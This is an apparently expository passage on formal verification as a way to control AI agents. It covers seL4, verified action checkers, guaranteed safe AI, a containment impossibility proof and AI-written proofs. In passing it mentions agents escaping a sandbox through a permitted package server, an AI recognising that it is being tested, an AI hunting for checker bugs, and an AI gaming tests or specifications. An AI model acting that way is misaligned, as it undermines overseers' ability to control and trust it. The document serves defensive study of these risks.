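People seem to pay more attention when the question is worth answering. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to run individual commands. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but they suggest that people read the plans. An agent should therefore ask for approval rarely, and about something its user can judge.

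For the building firm, the best time to ask is when an invoice has new bank details. The bank can pay known accounts automatically up to the limit. If an account is new, Maria can check it by phoning the supplier on the number in the firm's own records instead of the one in the email.

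## Verification: what can be proved about an agent

The building firm's payment limit protects it only if the bank's software applies the limit every time. The bank could test the software with a thousand payments, but an attacker would look for a case that nobody tested. Formal verification covers every case with a mathematical proof, checked by machine, that a system meets its specification, a precise written statement of what the system must and must not do.

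Engineers can try to prove that an agent's container is secure, that each of its actions obeys a rule, or that the model itself is safe. They have had far more success with containers than with models.

### The container

The best-known verified kernel is seL4. It is a microkernel, so it handles only basic jobs such as memory and communication between programs, and leaves file systems and most device drivers to ordinary programs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that seL4's code always does what an abstract description of the kernel requires. They believed this was the first proof of functional correctness for a complete general-purpose kernel. The proof rules out whole classes of programming errors that attackers exploit, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory.

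Researchers later proved that seL4 can also keep programs from reading or changing each other's data without authorisation. The verification company Proofcraft (2026) completed the last of these security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors in August 2026. The proofs hold for any program that runs on the kernel, including a hostile agent, so nobody has to analyse the agent first.

There is also some practical evidence. Ammann notes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

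These guarantees depend on assumptions, which seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists:

- The hardware works as its formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on Arm) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly.
- For confidentiality, secrets can leak only through channels that appear in the hardware model. Timing channels do not.

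A hostile program on seL4 might therefore still leak data through its timing, one of Lampson's covert channels. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes a defence called time protection. The operating system divides the shared cache between programs, clears the processor's other temporary storage whenever it switches programs, and makes every switch take the same time.

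The compiler is another possible weak point, because it translates the verified C code into the instructions the processor runs. Heiser (2026) thinks the usual compiler is likely to contain bugs. On some processors, an automatic tool solves this by proving that the translated code matches the C code.

Attackers do target such assumptions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) notes that people have hacked some formally verified systems through physical properties of the hardware.

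Verifying a kernel also doesn't ensure that its operator has authorised the right things. OpenAI's agents escaped through a package server they had permission to use, and seL4 would have left that connection open. seL4 would help much more against the flaws in a shared kernel that make ordinary containers risky.

### Each action before it runs

A program that checks an agent's actions against a rule can be small and contain no AI, so proving it correct is realistic. CaMeL's interpreter checks actions this way, but it comes without a proof that it tracks data correctly.

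Suppose the bank allows the building firm's agent to pay at most €2,000 at a time and €5,000 a day. The agent requests three payments of €1,900. Each is under €2,000, but together they come to €5,700, so the checker has to remember what it has already allowed. If *s* is the day's total so far and *p* is the requested payment, it should approve the payment only if

*p* ≤ 2,000 and *s* + *p* ≤ 5,000

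The total starts at zero, and no approved payment can take it above €5,000, so no sequence of payments can break the daily limit. This proof assumes that the checker handles requests one at a time and that the agent has no other way to pay.

*Tether* (2026) presents a verified policy engine of this kind, which tracks the security state as the agent acts. But an agent's shell commands are harder to judge than payments, because a script called "cleanup" could delete anything. A separate component of Tether runs commands in a sandbox and infers what they do from the processes, files and network calls involved. Tether's developers test this component with fuzzing. Even a perfect rule will fail if the rule checker receives an incorrect description of the action.

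Most operators rely on checks that nobody has proved correct, though these can still be worthwhile. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft moved control of its Azure SRE Agent out of the model and into the software around it. Previously, human review had limited what the agent could do alone, and permanent credentials had made it riskier.

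### The model itself

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, and none of them corresponds to a rule such as "do not delete live data". Testing every input is impossible, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces of text has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs that are 1,000 pieces long. A proof would have to cover them all by reasoning about the network's structure.

Researchers can prove limited properties of some neural networks, usually about how their outputs depend on their inputs. Ammann concedes that even for a network that controls a power grid, a direct proof of stability may not be tractable. Researchers in her programme are also interested in certificates, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. For a ball in a bowl, energy can serve as the certificate. If the ball's energy never increases and is too low for it to reach the rim, we can prove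 that the ball will stay in the bowl without calculating its path. An AI could search for a similar quantity in a more complicated system, and a small program could check that it has the right properties.

This approach suits machines with well-understood physics, but such a quantity is much harder to find for an agent with a shell and an email account. It is also hard to say what the proof should establish. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a requirement that a chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, and observe that nobody could verify this without a reliable way to extract the model's beliefs.

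### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, whose 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a way to get guarantees without understanding the model. They call it guaranteed safe AI. The AI's output takes effect only after a verifier approves it, and the system has three parts:

1. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
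2. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Some specifications, such as a rule that no payment may exceed €2,000, need no world model because they concern only the agent's output. A rule that no payment may bankrupt the firm, however, requires a model of the firm's finances.

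They mainly argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence, because testers may miss a serious flaw and an AI may recognise that it is being tested. They compare AI to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty of making AI safe, because an AI, unlike a bridge, could search for mistakes in the engineers' calculations.

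### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose an AI controls the valve that fills a village's 1,000-litre water tank. Each minute it decides how far to open the valve, which lets in at most 20 litres. The villagers draw between 0 and 15 litres a minute. The world model is

*L*ₜ₊₁ = *L*ₜ + *a*ₜ − *d*ₜ, with 0 ≤ *a*ₜ ≤ 20 and 0 ≤ *d*ₜ ≤ 15

where *L* is the water level, *a* is the water let in and *d* is the water drawn. The specification is that *L* never exceeds 1,000. A gate between the AI and the valve keeps the valve shut whenever the level is above 980 litres. The proof has three steps:

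1. The tank starts with no more than 1,000 litres.
2. If the level is 980 or less, the valve can add at most 20 litres, so the next level is at most 1,000.
3. If the level is above 980, the valve stays shut, so the level can't rise.

The tank therefore never overflows, even if the AI tries to flood the village. The proof holds for every amount of water in the range, so it doesn't depend on a prediction of how much people will use. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way, since an accurate and readable model of people may be impossible.

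However, the world model has no rain in it, and it assumes that the sensor works. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* in each step, a guarantee over *n* steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)ⁿ

If *ε* is one in a million per minute, the guarantee for a year of 525,600 minutes is about 59%. The true probability may be much higher, but the operator can't claim more without better evidence about the sensor and the weather.

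The proof also doesn't show that the AI is useful. An AI that never opens the valve satisfies the specification but leaves the village without water, so the operator would need a second rule about the minimum level.

### A tank that must do no harm

Now suppose the council adds a rule that the AI must not harm the villagers. There is a drought, and the AI has two ways to save enough water for 100 homes. It can cut off 10 homes for eight hours a night, or cut off all 100 for one hour.

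The first plan is better if harm means the total time that homes go without water (80 home-hours against 100), but the second is better if harm means the longest time that any one home goes without. Either plan could be dangerous for someone who uses a dialysis machine at home. A verifier can prove which plan satisfies a definition of harm only after someone has chosen the definition.

The council could define harm by comparison with what would happen if the AI did nothing. Without any action from the AI, the tank might run dry in August, so almost any rationing plan would count as harmless, including one that always cuts off the same 10 homes.

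Any measurable substitute for harm creates another problem. If the rule limits the hours without water, the AI can keep every tap running at a trickle. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as Goodhart's law, under which a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once an AI optimises for it. They also call harm a "vague predicate", because people disagree about borderline cases. One possible remedy they give is to learn specifications from human judgements, but those judgements usually fit many different definitions. Another is to write cautious rules that also forbid some harmless actions, but a sufficiently cautious rule may forbid all rationing.

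### Objections, and a British programme that changed course

Critics can also object that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans only if the world is predictable enough to model. They also argue that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

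The last reply is the best, because a regulator can dispute a written assumption. The argument about dangerous plans is weak because an attacker has to understand only one way in, while a verifier has to consider them all. Including uncertainty is honest, but the resulting guarantee may be too weak to use, as with the 59% for the tank.

Strong guarantees also impose what Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge is "a very high burden", even for fairly simple software. They hope to spread that burden over many systems, but a developer that skips verification can still release its model sooner.

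The British government's research agency ARIA has encountered this problem in its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. In 2024 the programme, under its first director, Dalrymple, planned to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in critical industries, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". By May 2026 his successor, Ammann, considered timely international agreement less likely. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* states that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

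ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building verification tools, and cancelled a planned second phase of work on physical systems. The programme now focuses on cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control as a demonstration.

ARIA dropped the specialised training partly because it expected ordinary AI models to acquire the same skills anyway, so the change is not evidence that the mathematics failed. But it does count against the hope that developers will accept a gatekeeper while anyone can use powerful models without one. A verified firewall is a more modest goal, and would be useful even if nobody adopts the rest of the proposal.

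### Why no program can recognise all harm

Even with a perfect definition of harm, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved this in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021).

The proof relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can always tell whether another program will stop or run forever. If one could, somebody could use it to write a program that obtains a prediction about itself and does the opposite, running forever if it is predicted to stop and stopping if it is predicted to run forever. The prediction would be wrong either way.

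Alfonseca and colleagues extend this to harm:

1. Suppose that a perfect harm-checker exists. It always finishes, and it correctly answers whether any given program will do harm.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Run *T* in isolation, so that it can't harm anyone while it runs.
3. Build a larger program that first runs *T* on *I* and then does something harmful.
4. The larger program does harm if *T* stops, and does none if *T* runs forever.
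5. The harm-checker's answer about the larger program therefore reveals whether *T* stops.
6. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so the perfect harm-checker doesn't exist.

For example, let *T* search for positive whole numbers that satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ with *n* greater than 2, and stop if it finds any. The larger program runs *T* and, if *T* stops, deletes a company's database. It is harmless only if no such numbers exist. That is Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians couldn't prove for more than 350 years, and a perfect harm-checker would have had to determine whether it was true.

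Alfonseca and colleagues define containment as blocking a program when it would do harm and allowing it otherwise. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so they conclude that containment is impossible too.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a checker that always answers and is never wrong, but it allows one that sometimes rejects safe programs. Such a checker could reject any program that contains a command to delete a database, unless someone supplies a proof that the command will never run. It would reject the Fermat program, which is harmless, but the company would lose very little. The checker is useful as long as it accepts enough of the programs people need.

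Developers can also restrict the programs. If the Fermat program may try only numbers up to 1,000, it must stop, and a checker can work out the result. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) observes that the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues covers only arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions would not help with a superintelligence, because people would want to use it on problems such as epidemics and climate change, which need general programs and information about the whole world.

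That is a fair objection to restricting the AI, but developers can restrict its surroundings instead. The seL4 microkernel can keep a program out of another program's memory without any test of whether the program is harmful.

Checking actions one at a time avoids the halting problem in a similar way. A monitor can let the Fermat search run indefinitely and block the deletion if the program ever attempts it. This doesn't require predicting what the agent will do, which Yampolskiy thinks is impossible when the agent is smarter than any human.

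This works well for a clear rule about deleting databases, but less well for a general ban on harm, because an action's effects may appear later and elsewhere. If an agent sends a program to another computer, the monitor faces the original question about that program. If it sends an email, the effect depends on who reads it. The operator can forbid both actions, but the agent would be less useful. In practice, defining harm is a bigger obstacle than the theorem.

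### Who verifies the verifier?

Yampolskiy argues in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) that people can trust a proof only as far as they trust the verifier that checked it. That verifier needs checking too, and so does the one that checks it. Extending this chain can bring confidence closer to certainty but never all the way. The chain usually ends with a human, whose mind nobody can verify.

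*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) applies this to AIs that supervise other AIs. If the supervisor is weaker than the system it audits, that system can change itself in ways the supervisor can't detect. If the supervisor is equally capable, it needs a supervisor of its own.

This is a serious problem for a chain of AIs, but less so for a proof checker, which can be far simpler than the system that wrote the proof. Finding a proof may take great ingenuity, but checking it only means confirming that each line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for this. People can read a program of that length, and independent teams can write their own versions and compare the results. The checker rejects any work that lacks a valid proof, however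 persuasive the AI is.

Yampolskiy is right that absolute certainty is unavailable, but engineers don't need it. The developers of seL4 consider an error in their proof checker very unlikely, and advise anyone worried to look at the assumptions about hardware and start-up code instead. A clever AI might search for a bug in the checker, so the checker's small size matters for security as well as convenience.

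### Proof became cheap in 2026

For decades, the main obstacle to formal verification was labour. Lin (2026) reports in *Paper Notes* that the original seL4 proof took about 11 person-years and 200,000 lines. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, so each line needed about 23 lines of proof. According to Lewis (2024), the proofs had grown to more than a million lines over 15 years.

In mathematics, AI agents greatly reduced this labour within a few months. Han (2026), in *China Science Daily*, reports that 15 people needed six years to write a machine-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, an important result about symmetry. An AI-assisted team from Tsinghua University and elsewhere proved that theorem and three later ones in about seven months. Larger projects then took weeks or days.

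| Machine-checked proof | Who wrote it | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, published in 2009 | People | About 11 person-years | 200,000 lines |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, September 2026 | Dozens of agents and one researcher | 11 days | 13 million lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups, October 2026 | Dozens of agents, directed by staff | 24 days | 43.1 million lines |
| Fermat's Last Theorem again, November 2026 | 1,000 agents | 28.7 hours | About 1.9 million lines |

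The company Axiom Math produced the October proof, which covers a result that identifies the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof involved about 100 mathematicians and ran to some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the project had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published arguments.

Anthropic produced both proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the second as a toy experiment. Its agents had a head start, including 47 results from the September proof and a list of 59 intermediate goals, so the times the two proofs took are not directly comparable. Nobody had to trust the agents' mathematics, because the proof assistant Lean checked every step. To contain the agents, Anthropic used sandboxes without internet access and a classifier that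 checked every command before it ran, but there was no proof that the classifier would catch a dangerous command.

Software may benefit next. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a framework for verifying xv6, a small operating system kernel used for teaching, with the help of AI agents. The framework covers details such as interrupts, power failures and devices that write directly to memory, some of which the seL4 proofs leave as assumptions. Software is still harder than mathematics in one respect, because companies often change their software and have to keep the proof up to date, while a theorem stays the same.

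### Deciding what to prove

Making proofs easier to produce helps only if they prove the right statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a separate program confirmed that the September proof's final statement matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library. That check was possible because Fermat's theorem fits on one line and mathematicians agree about what it means, whereas most software has no short, agreed statement of what it should do.

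A proof would help the shop whose postage program charged nothing for untested weights, because a proof covers every weight. ARIA therefore expects proofs to be harder to cheat than tests. But if the specification requires only that the price is never negative, a program that always charges zero satisfies it. A full specification has to give the price for every weight and destination, including whether a parcel of exactly 2 kilograms belongs in the lower band. An agent that is good at finding gaps in tests may also be good at finding gaps in specifications.

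Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and wants tools that help people examine those specifications and assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could find cases in which two proposed specifications disagree. In the shop example, the AI might show the owner a parcel of exactly 2 kilograms and the price each specification gives it. The owner still has to choose between them, and the AI may have missed a disagreement that would cost the shop more.

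The building firm has the same difficulty. Maria wants a guarantee that the agent pays only genuine invoices, but whether an invoice is genuine depends on what the supplier delivered and who wrote the email, and the bank's software can't observe either. She can instead ask for a proof that the agent pays only into accounts she has confirmed by phone. That rule is precise enough to verify, but a dishonest supplier with a confirmed account could still overcharge her.
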